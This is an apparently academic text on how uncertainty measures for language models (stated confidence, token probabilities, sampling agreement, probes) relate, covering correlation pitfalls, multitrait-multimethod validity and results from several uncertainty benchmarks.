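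The required closeness is not a matter of probability either. In the lecture *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) describes safety as modal, meaning that it depends on what happens in nearby possible cases. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.98 has a large log-odds margin, but that alone doesn't show that the answer would stay the same if the question were paraphrased. The principle is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that a model's self-reports track a single internal distance.

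Most critics attack the margin-for-error premise itself. Being safe from error about $C$ only requires that one doesn't falsely believe $C$ in any close case, so $C$ can fail in a close case as long as the belief disappears at the same point. Williamson acknowledges this, which is why he needs the assumption about limited discrimination. *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (2004) takes the objection further by arguing that the safety requirement is ambiguous. On one reading it is obviously true but useless to the argument, and on the other it is false. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) sums up the critics' case as the claim that the premise needs either an implausible reading of safety or extra assumptions that are just as implausible and resemble the paradox of the heap. Srinivasan replies that the appeals to safety are plausible, and that the premise then follows from an empirical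 assumption about the dispositions that structure the beliefs of creatures like us. Roughly, we tend to keep believing something in cases very similar to those in which we already believe it.

That seems a fair reply for people, but it doesn't automatically apply to software. A short script that reads the logits and prints "sure" whenever the margin is at least 2 has no such tendency, and it would be right at 2.0001. A language model's verbal confidence doesn't come from a script like that, and we need experiments to find out how finely it discriminates. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between the information that a system's internal states contain, the information it uses in keeping or abandoning a conclusion, and the information available to its assessment of itself. A hidden state might contain the margin to many decimal places while the words "95%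 sure" reflect it only crudely or not at all.

Williamson's argument also has narrower limits. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, grants that it may work against the luminosity of knowledge but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief, so it may not settle how well anyone can tell what they themselves believe. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, shows that the argument fails where the relevant parameter has the same value in all close cases. This happens with a language model if the close cases differ only in the random seed. The margin between two one-token answers is then identical in all of them, because the seed affects which token the model draws but not the probabilities. If the close cases are paraphrases, the margin can vary, and the argument can then apply.

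## What a correlation between two measures can show

Only data can settle how closely a model's stated confidence, its repeated answers or a probe's output follow its margin. Researchers usually score the same questions with two measures and compute a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For $n$ questions with scores $x_i$ and $y_i$, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

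Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, with tied scores sharing their average rank. It is 1 whenever both measures put the questions in the same order.

Suppose a model answers four questions with two possible answers each, and gives its top answer a probability of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The margins, measured in log-odds, are then 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Each list determines the other exactly, and their Spearman correlation is 1, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.86 because the relationship is curved. A paper that reports Pearson correlations can therefore get a different result just by switching from probabilities to log-odds.

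### Four kinds of agreement

A claim that two measures agree can mean that they rank questions in the same order, give similar numbers, are equally well calibrated, or detect errors equally well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the first three in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They point out that a correlation can be high even if the model's stated confidence is always too high, and that two sets of scores can be close just because both are concentrated in the same range.

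The four aren't fully independent. Identical scores agree in every way, and two measures with exactly the same order must have the same AUROC. Anything short of exact agreement leaves a lot of room, though. In each of these invented cases, measures A and B give confidences for the same 100 answers:

- **Similar order.** The model gets 98 answers right. A's confidences are evenly spaced from 0.95 to 1 and B's from 0.01 to 1. They put the correct answers in the same order, but A puts the two errors at the very bottom and B puts them at the very top.
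- **Similar numbers.** The model gets 50 answers right. A gives 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.49 to every error. B gives 0.51 to half of the correct answers and half of the errors, and 0.49 to the rest.
- **Equal calibration.** The model gets 50 answers right. A gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.1 to the others. B gives 0.6 to 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 0.4 to the others. Only half of A's high scorers are also B's.
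- **Equal error detection.** The model gets 50 answers right. Each measure gives its higher score to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and again only half of A's high scorers are also B's. A's two scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and B's are 0.95 and 0.85.

| Case | Spearman correlation | Average gap between scores | ECE of A and B | AUROC of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar order | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.005 and 0.51 | 1 and 0 |
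| Similar numbers | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Equal calibration | 0 | 0.40 | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Equal error detection | 0 | 0.40 | 0 and 0.40 | 0.7 and 0.7 |

In the first case, the two measures have a correlation of 0.88, even though one is a perfect error detector and the other is the worst possible one. The correlation gives every question equal weight, while AUROC only compares errors with correct answers. When a model is nearly always right, the correlation mostly depends on how the two measures order the correct answers among themselves, which doesn't affect AUROC.

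Something like the third case occurs with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared verbal confidence, probes and agreement among ten samples on five Qwen2.5 models. They used a standard breakdown of the Brier score, which is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

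Here $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are the mean confidence and the accuracy in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution is zero when every answer gets the same confidence. On the 842 questions that had all three scores, verbal confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Sample agreement had the better Brier score. The verbal scores were well calibrated but not very informative because they stayed close to the overall accuracy.

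### What correctness alone would produce

If two measures are related only because both tend to give errors higher uncertainty scores, their correlation follows from their AUROCs under a few assumptions. Half the answers are assumed to be correct. Each measure's scores are assumed to be normally distributed with variance 1 among both the correct answers and the errors, with a mean $d$ higher among the errors. Within each of these two groups, the two measures' scores are assumed to be independent.

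The score of a random error minus the score of a random correct answer is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 requires $d=0.954$. The errors average $d/2$ above the overall mean and the correct answers $d/2$ below it, which adds $d^2/4$ to the variance of each measure. The two measures share this shift and nothing else, so their covariance is also $d^2/4$. The correlation is

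$$r=\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}=\frac{0.227}{1.227}\approx 0.19$$

Two measures can therefore both be useful for finding errors and still correlate at only 0.19. If the proportion of correct answers is $a$ instead of one half, $a(1-a)$ replaces the $1/4$, and the correlation is lower still:

| AUROC of each measure | Correlation if 50% of answers are right | Correlation if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
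| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of normal distributions. For any two measures without ties, the Spearman correlation under the same independence assumption is $12\,a(1-a)(\text{AUROC}_1-\tfrac12)(\text{AUROC}_2-\tfrac12)$. With half the answers correct and both AUROCs at 0.75, this correlation is also about 0.19.

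A low correlation can be an advantage. In the normal case, averaging the two measures raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83, because their unrelated errors partly cancel. Averaging two measures that correlate perfectly would leave it at 0.75.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the scores have a correlation of $w$ among the correct answers and also among the errors, the overall correlation is $(w+0.227)/1.227$. This can be anything from −0.63 to 1, so we can't infer much from the AUROCs alone about how closely two measures should agree. A correlation well above 0.19, the value when $w=0$, suggests that the measures share something besides correctness, though that could simply be a tendency to give long questions higher uncertainty scores.

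### Measurement error

Ten new samples can give a different agreement rate, and a reworded prompt can change the stated confidence. Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that recurs when someone repeats the measurement in an equivalent way. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

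where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the measures would have without error. This is called the attenuation formula. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.80, the square root is about 0.45, so even two measures of exactly the same quantity would correlate at only 0.45. An observed correlation of 0.30 would mean a true one of 0.67.

Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, give the example of two researchers who each test 3,000 people for perceptual speed and general mental ability. The first uses tests with a reliability of 0.90 and finds a correlation of 0.45. The second uses shorter tests with a reliability of 0.60 and finds a correlation of 0.30. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.50 in both cases. Two studies of semantic entropy could report different correlations for the same reason if one sampled 20 answers per question and the other three.

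A correlation corrected for unreliability can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Schmidt and Hunter attribute this to sampling error or to using the wrong kind of reliability. The second cause is a concern with language models because running the same prompt twice gives almost the same token probabilities. Their reliability is therefore close to 1 over repeated runs, but it may be much lower over paraphrases. Researchers have to decide which kind of repetition counts as equivalent before applying the formula.

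The formula also fails when two measures share their errors, as the agreement rate and semantic entropy do when they come from the same ten samples. Correcting for unreliability then raises a correlation that the shared errors have already inflated. Schumacker also notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the measures themselves. A noisy score is no better at flagging a model's errors after the correction.

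With only two measures, unrelated errors always pull the correlation towards zero. With more than two, error can also make a measure look more distinctive than it is. Schmidt and Hunter describe a study in which verbal, spatial and quantitative ability each seemed to help predict job performance beyond what general mental ability predicted. Correcting for measurement error reduced these contributions to zero. Similarly, if four uncertainty measures were all noisy readings of one quantity, a regression predicting correctness from them would still give each a positive weight, because each would help average out the noise in the others. Positive weights therefore don't show that each measure captures a different facet of uncertainty.

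### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Errors of measurement lower a correlation, but mixing tasks can raise it a great deal. In this invented example, measures A and B are unrelated within each task:

| Task | Measure | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
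| Hard | B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The item-level correlation, computed across questions within one task, is 0 for both tasks, while the pooled correlation across all eight questions is 0.96. Both measures indicate that one task is harder, but they show no agreement about which questions within a task are more uncertain.

Averaging can raise the correlation between two measures. Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and answer probability over each combination of task, model and prompt, and the averages correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions, the mean correlation was 0.135. The 0.48 was partly due to combining instruction-tuned and base models, because the instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

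Some pooled correlations depend heavily on how researchers prepare the scores. Ghosh and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.09 between raw verbal confidence and probe scores, which rose to 0.83 after they recalibrated the scores within each combination of model and task. They attribute the rise mostly to differences in difficulty between those combinations, which makes sense because recalibration moves each score's average towards the accuracy for that combination.

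Differences between models cause the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100 across its models, and that confidence was a much better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. Similarly, Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the underlying "capabilities" that statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size.

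Pooling answers from different models can also hide agreement. Suppose measure A gives two answers from one model 0.8 and 0.9, and measure B gives them 0.2 and 0.3. For two answers from another model, A gives 0.3 and 0.4, and B gives 0.7 and 0.8. A and B rank each model's answers in the same order, but the correlation across all four answers is −0.92.

Pooled correlations can still be useful. For example, someone who receives a mixture of tasks and wants to send the hard questions to a human may care a lot about differences between tasks. But a claim about how two measures relate on individual questions needs item-level correlations. These can be low when all the questions in a task are about equally hard, because the real differences in uncertainty may be small compared with the noise.

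### Scores bunched near the maximum

Suppose the probability of the top answer rises in equal steps from 0.55 to 1 over ten questions. A model that stated these probabilities as percentages would have a correlation of 1 between the two measures. But it might say 95 for nearly everything:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
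| Stated confidence | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The correlation falls to 0.52, although the stated confidence never puts two questions in the opposite order from the probabilities. If question 5 had the single 90 instead, the correlation would be 0.06. When a measure takes so few distinct values, one or two questions can change the correlation substantially.

Ties cause the problem here. A narrow range alone doesn't, because correlation doesn't depend on units, and scores between 0.990 and 0.999 can correlate perfectly with scores between 0 and 1. In practice, ties and narrow ranges often occur together. Ghosh and colleagues found that 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. The other measure can also cluster. Zhang and colleagues report that the larger instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen answers probabilities close to 1.

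If a model gives 95 as its confidence on every question, the correlation between its stated confidence and any other measure is undefined. The stated confidence carries no information about individual questions, but the model's hidden states still might. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) found that all seven models failed a validity screen for numeric confidence, and that token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in the models' stated confidence. Cacioli adds that these results don't imply that the models lack an internal representation of uncertainty.

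### Convergent and discriminant validity

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that deciding whether different psychological tests measure the same trait takes two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring a trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of traits that are supposed to be different.

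Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, schoolchildren were scored on courtesy and honesty in two ways, by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courtesy and honesty go together, when much of that correlation came from measuring both traits with the same method.

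Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. Agreement between two prompts that both ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 is close to the reliability end, while agreement between stated confidence and a probe is much closer to the validity end.

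Their design needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Most comparisons of uncertainty measures have several methods but only one trait, so they can test convergence but not discrimination. A full test could add the ambiguity of the question as a second trait. A model can be unsure because it doesn't know a fact or because the question has several readings, and its sampled answers may vary in either case. One possible design would be:

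| Method | Lack of knowledge | Ambiguity of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-based | Low probability of the top answer | Probability of a letter that stands for "several readings" |
| Sampling-based | Disagreement among sampled answers | Disagreement among sampled restatements of the question |
| Verbal | Stated chance that the answer is wrong | Stated chance that the question has several readings |
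| Probe | Trained on whether answers are wrong | Trained on human labels of ambiguity |

These eight scores have 28 correlations between them. Twelve compare the same trait across methods, four compare different traits within one method, and twelve differ in both trait and method. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
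2. They should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, and in their view most tests of individual differences fail it. A model that outputs 95 for every kind of question, whether about its knowledge or about ambiguity, would also fail it.

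The test would also need an estimate of each score's reliability and questions that cover a wide range on both traits. Equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions about each kind of subject, familiar and obscure, would keep the two traits roughly independent. All eight scores should come from the same questions, with separate correlations for each model and task. The methods should share as few inputs as possible, so the sampling-based score shouldn't be the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities.

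Researchers have applied this approach to language models, but for personality traits. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires covering the same five traits, with 1,250 variations of the prompt taking the place of different people. They required correlations for matching traits to exceed those for different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Because both methods are rating-scale questionnaires, their agreement is closer to reliability than agreement between, say, stated confidence and sampling would be. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a matrix computed across 25 models, with one set of scores per model. A matrix like this for uncertainty measures would show whether models that are more uncertain by one measure are also more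 uncertain by another, but not whether the measures identify the same questions as uncertain.

When two methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them doesn't really measure it, or the trait is not a single thing. A weak correlation between stated confidence and semantic entropy is compatible with all three. Researchers have to rule out the first two before concluding that no single quantity exists. This requires knowing how reliable each measure is and testing whether one factor can explain the correlations among all of them.

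## Benchmarks that compare the measures

Most of the data on uncertainty measures comes from benchmarks. A benchmark runs many measures on the same questions, labels the model's answers as right or wrong, and ranks the measures by how well they pick out the wrong answers. Some benchmarks also report how much the measures agree with one another, which the ranking doesn't show.

### Rejecting the most uncertain answers

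Besides AUROC, many benchmarks use the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It imitates a system that hands its most uncertain answers to a human. Researchers remove answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and record the average quality of those that remain. They then compare the area under this curve, $A_U$, with the areas for random removal and for an oracle that always removes the worst answer first:

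$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_U-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a model gives two right answers (R) and two wrong ones (W), and four measures put them in different orders:

| Order, most certain first | Accuracy with 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers left | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R W W | 0.50, 0.67, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
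| R W R W | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| R W W R | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| W R R W | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | −0.29 |

The last two measures have the same AUROC, but PRR is lower for the one whose most certain answer is wrong, because that answer stays in the set until the end. The choice of score matters less with thousands of answers. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their measures by AUROC and by PRR for 12 combinations of task and model, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

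A table in which ten measures do about equally well on either score doesn't show that they flag the same answers.

### LM-Polygraph

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) wrote that research on these measures was still fragmented, with many studies that couldn't be compared. They built their benchmark on LM-Polygraph, an open-source library, and listed 29 implemented methods, from sequence probability to stated confidence. The benchmark's eleven tasks included question answering, translation, summarisation and checking individual claims in four languages.

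Later studies used code from the same library. Hobelsberger and colleagues used it for sequence probability and CoCoA, and Agnimo and colleagues used it for all their measures, without modification.

The library draws one set of sampled answers per question and uses it for every sampling-based measure. Differences between those measures therefore can't come from differences in the sampled answers. But random variation in the shared sample moves all the measures together, which raises their correlations with each other.

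Some scores also have misleading names. The score called "maximum sequence probability" is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the one called "perplexity" is the logarithm of perplexity. This matters only for statistics that depend on more than the order of the scores, such as a Pearson correlation.

### 46 measures on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 measures on three open models, Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They were largely limited to these older models because RAGTruth, their dataset for answers based on a supplied document, has human labels only for responses that a fixed set of models wrote. They fed those responses back through the same models to recover the token probabilities.

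The models made errors in 57% to 67% of the document-based responses, 74% to 89% of the long articles and 86% to 93% of the short answers. When asked about things that don't exist, they accepted the false premise 83% to 96% of the time. The smaller Llama model rejected it in only 72 of 2,000 responses, so every AUROC for that model and task depends on those 72 responses.

Here are the average AUROCs over the three models for some of the measures:

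| Measure | Supplied document | Short answers | Long articles | Non-existent entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens (baseline) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
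| Eccentricity (contradictions) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Claim-conditioned probability uses an entailment model to find which of the ten most probable tokens at each position keep the meaning and which contradict it. The token's score is the share of probability on those that keep the meaning, and the answer's score is the product of its token scores. The attention score adds up contributions from the model's attention weights. Eccentricity measures how dispersed the sampled answers are, here based on how strongly they contradict each other. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal representation lies from a distribution fitted to training examples.

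The baseline, which counts the tokens in the response, is hard to beat on two of the tasks, largely because of how errors are defined. One unsupported statement makes a document-based response bad, so a longer response has more chances to fail. A model that accepts a false premise tends to write at length about the thing that doesn't exist, while a refusal can be short.

For long articles, a response instead counts as an error if its quality score is below 0.5. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32. A response with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and is therefore an error, but no uncertainty measure should be expected to flag it. Even AlignScore, which checks the response against a reference answer, reached only 0.65 on this task.

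The 13-billion-parameter Llama model shows an extreme effect of length. On questions about non-existent entities, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76, while length-normalised probability, which differs only in correcting for length, had 0.25. Token count alone had 0.87. Sequence probability gave errors higher uncertainty scores than refusals largely because the errors were longer. Per token, the model usually assigned higher probability to its errors than to its refusals.

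To test the role of length, Agnimo and colleagues sorted the document-based responses into five groups by length. For the same Llama model, the share of responses with errors rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Within a group, token count predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still reached 0.64 to 0.75 in all five groups for Mistral, but they were near or below chance for both Llama models. Length therefore explains some of the results for some of the models, but not all the measures merely track length.

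Agnimo and colleagues advise against using Mahalanobis distance by default because it is often among the worst measures. However, its AUROC of 0.27 on document-based responses shows that it contains some information, since an uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing its sign would give 0.73, higher than any measure in the table. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data, so the distance may only be distinguishing these types of text. The reversed score would be unreliable anyway, because on short answers the distance has an AUROC of 0.50 with either sign.

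### Whether the rankings transfer

To compare rankings of measures, Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of measures and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
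|---|---|---|
| Same model, different tasks | 0.09 to 0.13 | about 55% |
| Non-existent entities, different models | 0.30 | 65% |
| Supplied document, different models | 0.34 | 67% |
| Short answers, different models | 0.66 | 83% |
| Long articles, different models | 0.71 | 86% |

Knowing which of two measures works better on one task is therefore hardly more useful than a coin toss for predicting which works better on another. Rankings transfer better between models, but the three models compared are of similar size and age, and two are from the same family, so the rankings may not carry over to a current reasoning model.

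Each task defines an error differently. That is a simpler explanation for at least some of the instability than the idea that the measures capture different kinds of uncertainty, each suited to its own task.

### Measures that rank answers alike

Agnimo and colleagues also compared the measures directly by computing Spearman correlations between them across individual responses. They did this separately for each task and model, then averaged over the 12 combinations. Because each correlation was computed within a single task, differences in difficulty between the four tasks can't inflate it. The paper shows results for the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, one of which is the token count.

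Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA form one group, with pairwise correlations of 0.78 or more. SentenceSAR, which combines the probabilities of sampled answers with their similarity, also belongs to this group but correlates less strongly with the other three. The token count and the attention score form a second group, with a correlation of 0.61. The contradiction-based eccentricity score correlates only weakly with all the other measures.

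Correctness can't explain the correlation of 0.78. The three measures in that group have average AUROCs of about 0.65. If they had nothing in common except that errors tend to score higher, they would correlate at no more than about 0.07 under the assumptions of the previous section.

Agnimo and colleagues consider the high correlations informative because the three measures are constructed differently. The measures do differ somewhat, but they also have much in common. All three use the token probabilities of the same answer, and sequence probability is one of CoCoA's two components. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability also both multiply over tokens, so a longer answer usually scores as more uncertain on both. Their agreement is therefore closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale.

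The weak correlations of eccentricity are harder to interpret. Eccentricity uses different inputs, the text of ten sampled answers and an entailment model's judgements about them. It also describes the question, while sequence probability describes one answer to it. Its AUROC varies by task, from 0.74 on short answers to 0.40 on document-based responses. Any of these differences could lower the correlations, as could noise from using only ten samples.

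All seven scores are logit-based or sampling-based. The clusters therefore show how some measures of these two kinds relate, but they leave out confidence that the model states as a number and probes trained on correctness.

### Why other benchmarks have other winners

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection of answers and reached a different conclusion. They took 250 questions from each of eight science and mathematics datasets and sampled ten long answers per prompt. For the multiple-choice datasets, the model judged each of the four options in a separate prompt. This gave 57,500 answers per model, and 685,000 in total from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

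One benchmark compared stated confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability and answer frequency (a form of the agreement rate). Answer frequency was the most reliable by a clear margin. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and mostly had no meaningful relation to correctness, though the gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many answers, both right and wrong.

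Claim-conditioned probability was one of the best all-round measures for Agnimo and colleagues, but it failed completely for Müller and colleagues, who judged measures by calibration. It failed mostly because it multiplies token scores, which gives long answers very low confidence. If each token in a 500-token answer has a score of 0.99, the product is 0.007, which is badly calibrated for an answer that is usually right. Such low values would not hurt AUROC as long as wrong answers had even lower ones.

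The calibration criterion also limited which measures could be compared. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity, token entropy and eccentricity because their scores don't run from 0 to 1, and semantic entropy partly because it would have required too much computation. Answer frequency also had an advantage in the multiple-choice sets because the model could only accept or reject an option. This made it easy to tell whether two samples agreed and avoided the errors that entailment classifiers make with free text.

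In a separate experiment with lettered options, Müller and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. The gpt-oss and Magistral reasoning models did the same, but the DeepSeek and Qwen ones spread it out more. A logit-based measure could therefore do well on one company's model and poorly on another's.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, examined a problem that AUROC and calibration plots leave out. To use a measure in practice, someone has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. They chose thresholds on one dataset to catch a given share of errors, applied them to another, and recorded how far the share actually caught was from the target. The average gap over all targets is their score, so lower is better. These are some of the results for an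 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested on trivia questions:

| Measure | Threshold from trivia | Threshold from other factual questions | Threshold from maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
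| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With a gap of 0.28, a threshold meant to catch 80% of the errors might catch only 52%. Thresholds on stated confidence missed their targets even when they were set on the same kind of question. Ties are a likely cause. If most answers have a stated confidence of 95, moving the threshold past 95 changes the share of errors caught in one large jump.

Bakman and colleagues tested 19 methods, and only four stayed below 0.10 in every setting, including those with a second model, GPT-4o-mini. These were semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which weights token probabilities by how much each token matters to the answer. The attention score did as well as any method when the threshold was set on trivia questions, but it was one of the worst when the threshold was set on maths problems. Its scores probably shift between short factual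 answers and long calculations, which doesn't affect an AUROC computed within one dataset.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on four datasets and concluded that CoCoA was the most reliable overall. Their AUROCs support this less clearly than the summary suggests:

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
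| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

CoCoA is slightly ahead on two datasets, tied on one and clearly behind on the maths problems. The lead on SQuAD is 0.008 and depends on about 34 wrong answers, so it could easily be due to chance. CoCoA has the lowest calibration error on SQuAD and GSM8K, but not on the other two.

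The measures also didn't all score the same answers. On TriviaQA, the answers that came with a stated confidence were right 50% of the time, while those scored by sequence probability were right 61% of the time. Some of the difference between 0.700 and 0.841 may come from the answers rather than the measures.

No study here includes a model released after August 2025, and no two use the same combination of tasks, models and criterion. Studies that differ in these ways would be likely to disagree about the best measure even if every measure were an imperfect estimate of the same thing.

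### When a combination helps

If two measures carry different information about errors, using both should work better than using either alone. For the two normally distributed measures of the previous section, each with an AUROC of 0.75 and $d=0.954$, the gain depends on their correlation $w$ among the correct answers and among the errors. The AUROC of their average is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{average}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+w}}\right)$$

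| Correlation $w$ within each group | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.8, roughly that of the most strongly correlated group of measures in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, adding a second measure raises AUROC by only about 0.01. Weakly correlated measures can add much more, but only if both are informative. Averaging a measure that has an AUROC of 0.75 with an uncorrelated one at 0.50, which is chance level, lowers the AUROC to 0.68.

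CoCoA shows both effects. Agnimo and colleagues tested three versions, each of which multiplies a logit-based score by the average dissimilarity between the answer and other samples. The table gives the AUROC of the logit-based score alone, followed by that of the combination:

| Logit-based score | Supplied document | Short answers | Long articles | Non-existent entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
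| Length-normalised probability | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.39 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.44 → 0.40 |

The combination adds 0.02 to 0.05 on short answers and long articles, makes almost no difference on document-based responses, and subtracts 0.04 to 0.07 on non-existent entities. This pattern makes sense because many purely sampling-based measures do well on short answers but are no better than guessing on non-existent entities. The gain depends on the task at least as much as on the two measures.

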